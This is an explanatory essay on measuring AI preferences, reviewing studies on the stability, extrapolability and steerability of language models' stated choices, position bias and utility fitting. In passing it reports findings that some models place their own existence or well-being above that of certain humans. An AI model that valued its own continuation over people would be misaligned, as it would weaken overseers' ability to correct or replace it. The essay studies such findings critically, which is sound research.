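# Stability, extrapolability and steerability: three assumptions behind claims about AI preferences

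## What are the three assumptions, and which claims depend on them?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. For some years researchers have given such models survey questions, moral dilemmas and pairs of outcomes, and reported the answers as the models' preferences. A preference in this sense is a disposition to choose one thing over another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way to set aside whether AIs are conscious or feel pleasure.

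People disagree about how far the models' answers support general claims, such as the claim that a model values some human lives above others. Hardly anyone disputes what the models answered.

That argument became public in February 2025, when a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The group had given 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 ("You receive a pet parrot", "AIs gain the legal right to own property") and asked which they would prefer. The choices were consistent with one another, and more so in larger models, and the group concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". In its starkest example, the group calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It described results like this as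 "deeply ingrained biases". In its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, the Center for AI Safety told general readers that models had "implicit, structured worldviews", that some placed their own existence above the well-being of certain humans, and that developers could steer such preferences.

In a reply from MIT, *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that findings of this kind rest on three assumptions, which they named stability, extrapolability and steerability, and that leading models do not meet them in general. Most of their paper concerns the narrower topic of cultural alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects what people in a given culture commonly think desirable and proper. But one experiment revisited the comparison of lives, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when the scale included that option. Khan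 and colleagues presented the work in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. When Mazeika and colleagues presented their own paper later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they kept the claim about coherent value systems and did not cite the MIT study.

### Asking a model what it prefers

In the Center for AI Safety's experiments, the prompt (the text given to the model) described two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only a letter. This forced choice produces tidy data, but *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) notes that it combines the strength of a preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. A model that strongly favours A and a model that is indifferent may both print "A".

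Rating scales give more information than a simple choice between two options. A typical one, which survey researchers call a Likert scale, runs from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". A five-point scale has a neutral midpoint. Removing it leaves a four-point scale, which is also a forced choice but lets respondents express a weak preference.

How many times a researcher has to ask a question depends on the sampling temperature. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the temperature setting governs how the program picks among them. At 0 it always takes the most probable piece, and at 1.0 it draws at random according to the probabilities. Suppose "A" has a probability of 60% and "B" has 40%. At temperature 0 the model will almost always answer "A", so someone counting answers could not tell a 60% probability from a 99% one. At 1.0 about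 six answers in ten will be "A". Mazeika and colleagues worked mostly at 1.0 and asked each question twenty times, ten in each order of the options, while Khan and colleagues worked mostly at 0.

Training also affects how a model's answers should be interpreted. Developers commonly finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and the training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. Khan and colleagues point out that this rewards answers the judges approve of, which does not guarantee that the model can accurately portray anyone else's outlook. It also means that a model may say all lives are equal simply because judges liked that kind of statement.

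Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences. Researchers disagree about which choices count as revealed. Mahajan and colleagues include any choice a model makes inside a detailed moral dilemma, even an invented one. Wang and colleagues reject this. They object that in an earlier experiment, where researchers told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley, the model would not plausibly have inferred that it faced an actual choice. In their own experiments, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it determines which studies count as evidence about behaviour.

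### The three assumptions

*Stability*, as Khan and colleagues define it, means that cultural alignment "generally remains consistent across semantic-preserving variations in evaluation methodology", rather than being mainly a product of prompt design. One of their variations changes whether the answers to "How important is religion in your life?" run from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse. The question is the same, so a stable model should give the same answer.

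*Extrapolability* is the assumption that a model's alignment with a culture on a few issues generally predicts its alignment with that culture on others, so that a limited sample is enough to characterise the model. For example, if a model's views on hierarchy at work resemble those of people in Japan, its views on thrift should tend to resemble theirs too. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work by Shibani Santurkar and others that gave reason to doubt this assumption. In that work, OpenAI models that typically expressed liberal opinions expressed conservative ones on religion.

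*Steerability* holds if people can reliably prompt models "to embody coherent cultural stances" that accurately reflect particular human cultures. A model that changes its answers dramatically when told to answer as a typical Nigerian is steerable in this sense only if the new answers resemble those of actual Nigerians.

The three assumptions apply to preferences in general, not only cultural ones. An expressed preference is the answer a model gives when asked to choose, rate or rank. Stability means that this preference stays the same under changes that don't affect the question's meaning. Extrapolability means that preferences measured on a narrow set of questions predict unmeasured preferences or behaviour. Steerability means that people can reliably make a model adopt a specified set of preferences, through prompting or other means, such as further training.

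This is broader than what Khan and colleagues wrote, although they lean towards the broader view themselves. They discuss "stable, coherent, and steerable preferences" in general, and their experiment on human lives has little to do with culture as surveys measure it. Their version of steerability covers only prompting, and its target is the survey answers of real populations. A model could do badly at impersonating fifteen nationalities and still follow an instruction to favour cheap flights over fast ones. Their version of extrapolability covers predicting survey answers from other survey answers. The broader version also covers predicting conduct from survey answers, which their extrapolability experiments did not test. So a failure on the cultural version is evidence against the broader one but does not disprove it.

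Coherence is a separate property, and much of the 2025 dispute depends on the difference. Choices are coherent if they fit together, for instance if a model that picks A over B and B over C does not then pick C over A, which would be a cycle. A model can be perfectly coherent within one format and produce a different, equally coherent ranking in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features, and the models it studied rarely produced cycles. The Center for AI Safety group's main finding was about coherence, though they also ran checks with altered wording, languages and option labels. The MIT group did not test for cycles, so to a fair extent the two groups measured different things.

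### Which claims need which assumption

Claims about a model's preferences differ in how much they take for granted.

| Claim | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| The model picked A in this test | None |
| The model prefers A | Stability |
| The model favours things like A | Extrapolability |
| The model can be made to prefer B | Steerability |

A report that a model picked A records an event, and it is safe as long as it gives the model, the prompt and the settings. Saying that the model *prefers* A adds that it would still have picked A if the options had been reordered or the question reworded, which assumes stability. Saying that it favours things like A adds a prediction about questions it hasn't been asked, which assumes extrapolability. That claim will usually need stability too, since a choice that changes with the order of the options is a poor basis for predicting other choices.

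Steerability is somewhat separate from the other two assumptions. A model with no settled preferences might still reliably adopt one when instructed, and a model with very settled preferences might not change them. But the resulting preference must also be stable. If a model favours B after an instruction but stops favouring it when the researcher rewords the next question, the researcher has made it pick B without giving it a preference for B.

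Few published claims stay in the first row. The claim about a ten-for-one exchange of lives assumes that the preference is stable and that the curve the researchers fitted to many separate choices can be trusted. Calling a preference "deeply ingrained" also implies that it is stable. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny ranking one country's people above another's "if asked outright". They take the pattern across many forced choices to be the model's real valuation and the denial to be superficial. A sceptic can take the same two facts as a sign that the preference depends on how the question is put. Which reading is better depends on whether the two prompts test the same thing. It isn't obvious that they do, because the model has to describe its own views in one and pick an option in the other.

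The conclusion that models have *value systems* also depends on extrapolability, since a system of values should apply to outcomes outside the list of 500. So does the claim in the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, a Harvard media release, that the decisions of leading models "reveal a hidden value hierarchy". Wang and colleagues build both stability and extrapolability into their definition, "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". Their finding that models are averse to tedium comes from comparing three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and converting Roman numerals) with three creative ones, so applying it to tedious work in general is a modest extrapolation. The Center for AI Safety's statement that developers can steer a model's preferences belongs in the last row.

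### How the MIT group set up its tests

Khan and colleagues used five models: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Unless they note otherwise, they set the temperature to 0, ran each query three times and averaged the results. At that setting the three runs should nearly always agree, so random sampling is unlikely to explain a shift between two formats. The experiment on human lives, however, used only GPT-4o, at temperature 1.0, to match the original study.

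Their material came from three places.

- The Values Survey Module, a questionnaire from the tradition of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions. The answers yield scores on six cultural dimensions: power distance, individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. Khan and colleagues kept the 65 countries with complete human data and used the survey to test extrapolability. They divided the countries at random among the five models, thirteen each, and told each model to answer as a person from the country in question.
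- GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They selected 180 questions on a four-point scale, with human answers from 15 countries, and used them for stability and for steerability.
- For a less direct test they took cover letters from a set of 813 written for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters for each Hofstede dimension in two opposite tones, one individualist and one collectivist for example, which made 600 pairs. The five models then rated the letters while the researchers varied the scale, the role in the prompt and whether the model had to give reasons.

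The cover letter task is meant to show preferences through a decision, without asking the model to describe its values. It would probably still not count as revealed preference by the standard of Wang and colleagues, because nobody gets hired. Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the letters it later helped judge. The study also has no human ratings of the same pairs, so we can't tell how much a human recruiter's choices would have varied under the same changes.

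To compare scales of different lengths, the researchers converted ratings to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible rating and dividing by the width of the scale. A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5. When comparing ratings of letter pairs with ratings of single letters, they used a range from −1 to 1 to keep the direction of the preference. They report the effect of switching between two formats as a weighted mean difference, $|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$, where $\mu$ is the average rating in a format and $w$ is that format's share of the ratings. If the shares are equal, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.1, so doubling the reported figure gives the ordinary difference. To judge whether an effect could be chance, the researchers shuffled the ratings between formats 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an effect at least as large.

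The study is dated because all five of its models were available by early 2025, and several generations have followed. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models are more stable under changes irrelevant to the task, at least when they choose between risky and safe options.

### The paper and the headline

The press simplified the MIT result. According to MIT News, TechCrunch reported that the researchers had concluded AI does not develop "value systems" over time. It also quoted Stephen Casper, one of the three authors, as saying his biggest takeaway from the research was that models do not really have a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are instead "imitators deep down who do all sorts of confabulation".

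In the paper itself, Khan and colleagues make the weaker claim that the three assumptions do not hold in general for leading models. A handful of clear failures is enough to establish that. They allow that the assumptions may hold in particular circumstances, and they list work by Mazeika and colleagues among the studies that argue for such cases. They also caution against taking their results to show that evaluations of cultural alignment are "fundamentally invalid". The study did not follow any model over time, so none of its experiments support the "over time" in the headline.

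The headline does have some basis in the same paper, though, which describes model outputs as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". That description is close to Casper's remark and generalizes beyond the five models and three sets of questions tested. His word "imitators" goes further still by offering a cause. The MIT experiments vary the prompt and record the rating, but they do not examine how training produced the answers. A model with real but weak preferences could also change its answers when the format changes.

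## What would a model have to do to satisfy each assumption?

Khan and colleagues define stability as alignment that "generally" remains consistent across formats, and steerability as something prompts achieve "reliably", but they don't specify how much change is too much. Any model's answers will vary a little, so a usable test needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the claim. A shift of five percentage points hardly matters if a model picks A 90% of the time, but it could reverse the result if the model picks A 52% of the time.

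### Stability

A preference is stable enough to support a claim if the variation due to format is small compared with the difference being claimed. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, expressed this comparison as a ratio. They put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models and calculated three standard deviations: that of a model's answers when one prompt was repeated, that of its answers across 30 versions of the instructions, and that of the average answers across models.

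$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{repeats}} + \sigma_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma_{\text{between models}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to interpret, as it was for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. The criterion is harsh because the formula adds standard deviations even though independent sources of noise partly cancel. For example, standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5, but the formula counts them as 0.7.

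The choice of denominator matters more. Dividing by the spread between models suits claims that one model is more religious or more trusting than another. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be tiny and small variations would fail the test, even though the shared preference might be firm. Wide disagreement between models can also make unstable answers look stable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the models disagreed so widely that the median ratio passed comfortably at 0.57, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's own answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale when only the instructions changed.

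Khan and colleagues instead compared format effects with the standard deviation between countries in their human survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison suits claims about which culture a model resembles. The test is more lenient than the 0.114 threshold suggests, because the effect measure is weighted. A model with equal shares of answers in each format exceeds the threshold only if its averages for the two formats differ by more than 0.228.

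Random sampling, wording and position can all make answers vary, and a researcher has to separate them because they need different remedies. Repeating an identical prompt measures the variation due to sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 to 34% of the variance in such tasks lay between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. Anyone who takes one sample per wording will mistake some of this variance for an effect of wording. Wording also has an effect of its own. For questions with a correct solution, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that two answers were more likely to be split, one right and one wrong, when they came from two equivalent wordings than when they came from the same wording.

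Averaging over many repeats and many wordings reduces both kinds of noise. It doesn't remove errors caused by choices the researcher holds fixed, such as the temperature or the scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. Similarly, if a thousand questions all list X first, the estimated preference for X will be very precise but will still include any effect of its position.

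### Separating preference from position

Suppose a model picks X over Y 90% of the time when X is listed first and 30% of the time when X is listed second. Does it prefer X?

A logistic choice model answers this by treating preference and position as two influences that add together. They add on the scale of log-odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that 50% is 0 and anything above 50% is positive. Call the preference for X $d$ and the pull of the first position $b$. When X comes first the two work together, and when it comes second they oppose each other:

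$$d + b = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20 \qquad\qquad d - b = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.85$$

Half the sum of the two results gives $d \approx 0.67$, and half the difference gives $b \approx 1.52$. So the model does prefer X, but position has more than twice the weight of the preference. With no position effect, it would pick X about 66% of the time. If it had no preference between two options, it would pick the first one 82% of the time.

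The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Here the average is 60%, which is too low. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, for models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Averaging removes the direction of the bias, but a strong pull towards one position also makes the content affect the choice less. Near indifference, the measured preference shrinks by a factor of about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the gap between how often the model picks the first and the second of two equally good options. In the example, $D$ is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64, so the factor is 0.59. This matches the result, since the log-odds of 60% are 0.41, about three-fifths of 0.67. Averaging doesn't create a preference where there is none, because if $d$ is 0, the average is exactly 50%.

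If X always comes first, no amount of data can separate the model's preference from its position bias. The simplest fix is to ask each pair in both orders, but *DIAL* (2026), which traces this kind of statistical model to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977, shows that some designs with only one order per pair also work. Suppose three questions list A before B, B before C, and C before A. The preferences cancel around the loop, so the three log-odds of choosing the first option add up to $3b$. A model with a strong pull to the first position will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, so a cycle that looks like incoherent values may come from position bias alone. Wang and colleagues note that models with strong position biases are more likely to produce such cycles, though they count these as incoherent whatever the cause.

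With one pair and two orders, the calculation always fits, because there are two equations and two unknowns. It is a test only when one value of $b$ has to fit many pairs. Wang and colleagues fitted one $b$ per model for a set of questions to answer and another for a set of work tasks to perform. They report the results on the Elo scale from chess, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the $b$ of 1.52 above would be about 264 points. Values that large are common. The largest was 964 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on work tasks, or odds of 257 to 1 for the first option. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had much smaller biases, averaging 94 points on questions compared with 230 for the other models.

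The bias also changed with the material. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the second option by 200 points on questions and towards the first by 344 on work tasks. So a single measurement of a model's position bias can't be used to correct for it everywhere. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a similar spread when models chose between two texts. The order decided from 8 to 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

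### Extrapolability

To test extrapolability, a researcher measures a model's preferences in some cases and checks how well they predict the cases left out. Success is stronger evidence when the omitted cases differ more from the measured ones. Predicting the model's choice between two outcomes is fairly easy if it has already compared each of them with other things. Predicting its preferences on a new topic is harder, and predicting its behavior in a task is harder still.

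Predictions should also be more accurate than a simple baseline. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the median correlation between two models' rankings of question categories was 0.79, so someone who had never tested a given model could predict its ranking fairly well by copying another model's. Measurements of the model itself count only to the extent that they improve on this baseline.

Studies often report extrapolability as a correlation, $r$, and a modest correlation predicts less than people tend to expect. Suppose two traits follow normal distributions across models, and a particular model is above the median on the first. The probability that it is also above the median on the second is

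$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula can be derived geometrically. After rescaling, the two traits become two directions in a plane, and the models are spread evenly around a central point. Models above the median on one trait fall in one half of the plane. The half-planes for the two traits overlap more as the correlation rises, and the formula gives the share of the first that lies within the second.

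| Correlation | Chance of also being above the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.3, which many researchers would publish, the prediction is right six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. With only twenty models, an observed correlation of 0.3 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.16 to 0.66. A correlation across models does not by itself show how a single model's choices on one topic relate to its choices on another.

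### Steerability, and why it is compatible with stability

To be steerable, a model has to move its answers towards a target that the researcher named beforehand, without overshooting it. A model told to answer as someone from a religious country may overshoot by calling religion "very important" on every question, including ones where many people in that country would not. The researcher should also try targets far from the model's default answers, because a model whose defaults already match the target can pass without changing them.

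Changing one preference should leave the others unchanged. If a travel company instructs a model to favour cheap flights over fast ones, the model should not also start to favour cheap hotels over safe ones, unless the company wanted that. Finally, the change has to persist throughout a long conversation and when the question is reworded.

A model can be both stable and steerable because the two requirements concern different changes. Its answers should stay the same under changes that don't affect the question and adjust to changes that do.

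One experiment can test both stability and steerability. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models (up to 14 billion parameters). They told each model to answer as each of five people, which should change the answers. They also prepared five equivalent versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols. Switching between these versions should not change the answers. Combining them gave 625 ways of presenting each item for each person. For many items, switching versions explained more of the variation in answers than changing the person did. The researchers acknowledge that the five descriptions may have said too little about personality to make much difference.

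Stability alone proves little, since a program that always prints "3" would be perfectly stable but not steerable at all. Schwager and colleagues found that some changes to the prompt hardly affected the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, and they attribute this to the model's failure to process that part of the prompt.

All this depends on agreement about which changes alter the question, and people often disagree. Khan and colleagues asked models to rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach, and counted differences between the roles' ratings as instability. They argue that the roles "should not elicit different views on cover letter quality". This is debatable, because an applicant may admire a bold letter that a manager would reject, and a model that reflected this would be following its instructions well. Nguyen and Ahmad likewise treat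 "world citizen" as another phrasing of "human being", though a survey researcher might expect a world citizen to have less national pride.

Requests for reasons are another hard case. Khan and colleagues assume that a question keeps its meaning when they ask the model to explain itself before rating or change the number of points on the scale. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* requires equivalent prompts to keep the answer format and the amount of reasoning fixed. By that rule, both changes create a different measurement, and researchers should report its results separately instead of counting them as noise. The models' answers can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the question means. Schwager and colleagues concede that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively. The best safeguard is probably to decide which changes preserve meaning before collecting data, ideally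 with people who don't know which result the researchers hope for. Otherwise a paper on stability could count a shift as instability while a paper on steerability counts the same shift as success.

### How people do on the same tests

People fail some of these tests badly, and it would be strange to hold models to a standard that no human could meet. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

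If both answers came from a single set of values, the students should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Instead, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. They weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed as when they didn't.

The psychologists then checked whether carelessness could explain this. They supposed that each student had one true preference and sometimes reported it wrongly, with separate error rates for choosing and for pricing. If $p$ is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, they estimated from the data that $p(1-p)$ was 0.295, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The closest possible value, 0.25, requires $p$ to be 0.5, and reversals would then be equally common in both directions. But the expected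 kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1%. Researchers could use the same check on models. If a change of format pushes answers almost entirely one way, random sampling is not the reason.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash after careful instruction, and 11 still reversed their preferences at least sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed 11 students and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after the experimenter described a series of trades that would steadily drain their points. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later reported reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

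People can rank products consistently even when the amounts they would pay depend heavily on an arbitrary number. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

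Coherent choices don't necessarily reveal values. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people's choices may fit together because they remember their earlier ones and try to be consistent. A model that receives each question in a fresh conversation can't do this, because it has no memory of its other answers. But the questions usually share a template, and if the template pushes every answer in the same direction, the model's choices could be just as orderly as people's and just as dependent on an arbitrary starting point.

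Psychologists have long studied extrapolability in people. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, and the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. By the table above, knowing that a boy was more outgoing than most at meals would raise the chance that he was more outgoing than most at games from 50% to 54%. Walter Mischel gathered such findings in a 1968 book that many psychologists took as an attack on the idea of personality. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts the dispute that followed.

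The most widely accepted reply, associated with Seymour Epstein, was that single observations are noisy and researchers should average over many. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, supports this. If behavior in single situations correlates at $r$, averages over $k$ situations correlate at $\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$. With $r$ at 0.14 and 21 situations, the correlation is 0.77. So a boy's average at one camp would predict his average over 21 similar situations quite well, but it would be almost no help in predicting how he would behave at dinner.

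Mischel did not dispute the averages, but he thought they discarded information about how a person's behaviour varies between situations. Two people may be equally aggressive on average, though one is aggressive only towards subordinates and the other only towards superiors. If each keeps to his pattern, the variation is part of his character rather than measurement error. Mischel saw no reason to expect similar behaviour in different situations unless they were "functionally equivalent in meaning", and judging whether they are equivalent is the same problem as deciding which changes matter.

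### No preference, or only a local one?

A model may fail a stability test for at least three reasons. It may have no preference, in which case it should choose each option 50% of the time once the researcher removes the effect of position. It may have a weak preference, like the 0.67 in the worked example, that format effects hide. That preference would appear in every format once the researcher separated it from those effects. Or it may have a local preference, which holds within a format but differs between formats. A local preference should persist through repetition and rewording within one format and predict omitted cases there, as Mischel's patterns do.

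A pass or fail on the overall test doesn't show whether a model has a weak general preference or local preferences that point in opposite directions in different formats. Epstein's approach, averaging over many formats, can detect a weak general preference but will hide the local ones. To find those, we need separate results for each format.

The human evidence makes it hard to argue that instability alone rules out a preference, unless one would say the same of the gamblers. But it doesn't excuse every failure. Choosing between bets and pricing them are different tasks, and so, to some extent, are comparing two cover letters and rating each alone. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment in which people favoured one political candidate when they judged the two separately and the other when they saw them side by side. A model has much less reason to answer differently when the labels A and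 B are swapped.

A local preference supports only a local claim, such as that the model prefers X when it cannot abstain. That may still be worth knowing. If a company screens applicants with one fixed prompt, the preference the model shows under that prompt affects who gets an interview, even if the model would choose differently under another prompt.

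## Does fitting a utility function show that a model has coherent preferences?

The best evidence that models have settled preferences comes from experiments in which researchers ask thousands of questions in a single format. If a model answered each forced choice at random, its answers would not form a ranking, and knowing some would not help predict the rest. Mazeika and colleagues showed that the answers of large models do form a ranking, and that the ranking predicts new choices well.

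### From choices to utilities

Their list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 possible pairs, which is too many to ask about, so they used 8,965 for each model. They started with a random set in which every outcome appeared twice and estimated the utilities from it. They then kept adding pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. This saves effort because comparing a kayak with an asteroid impact reveals little beyond what comparing a kayak with a horse would. They ran twenty trials per pair, so each model answered about 179,000 prompts. If a model picked the kayak in 14 of the 20 trials, they recorded a 70% preference for the kayak.

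They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

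where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5. The fraction is 1.41 and $x$ wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, $x$ wins only 76% of the time. So the fitted model can explain a lukewarm preference in two ways, by a small difference in utility or by a utility that varies a lot.

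A computer adjusts the 1,000 numbers (a mean and a spread for each outcome) until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. The researchers then use the fitted means to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. They predict that the model will usually choose the outcome with the higher mean. These predictions were correct 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a program that answers at random.

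They also drew random triples of outcomes and looked for cycles. Cycles have a practical cost. Someone whose preferences form a cycle will pay a little for each swap and end up holding the original item with less money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* raises this "money pump" as a danger for people who let a model trade on their behalf. The cycle rate reported for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%, compared with 33% for random answers. (Mazeika and colleagues write that the rate drops below 1% for the largest models, which is hard to square with their own figure for GPT-4o.)

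Both measures improved with general ability, which the group assessed using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate.

Other results go beyond what a good ranking would guarantee. In models with higher MMLU scores, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple linear formula applied to a model's internal activations could also predict the utilities, which would not happen if the ranking existed only in the researchers' analysis. Its predictions were poor in a model with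 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and almost as good as the fitted utilities themselves in one with 70 billion.

### Checks and a replication

To test whether the utilities depended on the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues measured them again in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalization and spacing, added typos, reworded the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long stretches of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, and above 0.99 across different temperatures.

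These are good checks, but a correlation over a very mixed list can miss small changes in the ranking. When a list runs from global devastation to a gift of $500,000, the correlation can stay high even if outcomes of similar value change order. The lives of people from two countries may well be outcomes of similar value. Every variation also kept the forced choice between two options.

Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes show position bias, picking the same letter when the two options are swapped. When the preference was weak, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The researchers argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They add that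 averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit better.

The example fits their explanation, but it also fits ordinary position bias. A model will favour the first option in both orders whenever its position bias is stronger than its preference, even if it slightly prefers the car. Averaging would improve the fit in either case. Because averaging can weaken a real preference but cannot create one, the main result depends little on which explanation is right.

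Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. For each model, they fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Across the 28 fits, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889. In the first three domains the outcomes were numbers of lives saved ("60 giant pandas are saved from dying"), so a tendency to save more lives must account for some of the accuracy. But accuracy still averaged 0.921 for the policy proposals, which were not counts of lives. The basic finding has therefore held up, although how highly a model ranked an outcome had no reliable effect on how well it wrote when offered that outcome as a reward.

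### How the exchange rates work

The claim about American and Japanese lives takes one more step. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving various numbers of people, $N$, and drew a curve through the results:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of numbers at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the ratio is

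$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

A rate of ten to one means that the fitted curves predict an even split in GPT-4o's choices between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, not that it would reliably let the ten Americans die.

The rate also depends on $a$, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. If the gap between the countries stays the same, halving $a$ turns a rate of 10 into 100. An alarming figure could therefore come from strong favouritism or from a weak response to the number of lives, and these are different faults. The curves fit GPT-4o's utilities closely (the group dropped any whose average squared error exceeded 0.05), so the figure is a fair summary of the forced choices. By the same method, GPT-4o would exchange about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.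 These rankings may not mean anything outside forced choice, since GPT-4o chose "no preference" between countries when the MIT group allowed it to.

### A cheap fit

A utility function can represent any complete set of choices without ties or cycles, because one can rank the outcomes and give higher numbers to the higher-ranked ones. Philosophers have therefore objected that such representations are too easy to construct. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) takes this objection from Yoaav Isaacs and applies it to language models.

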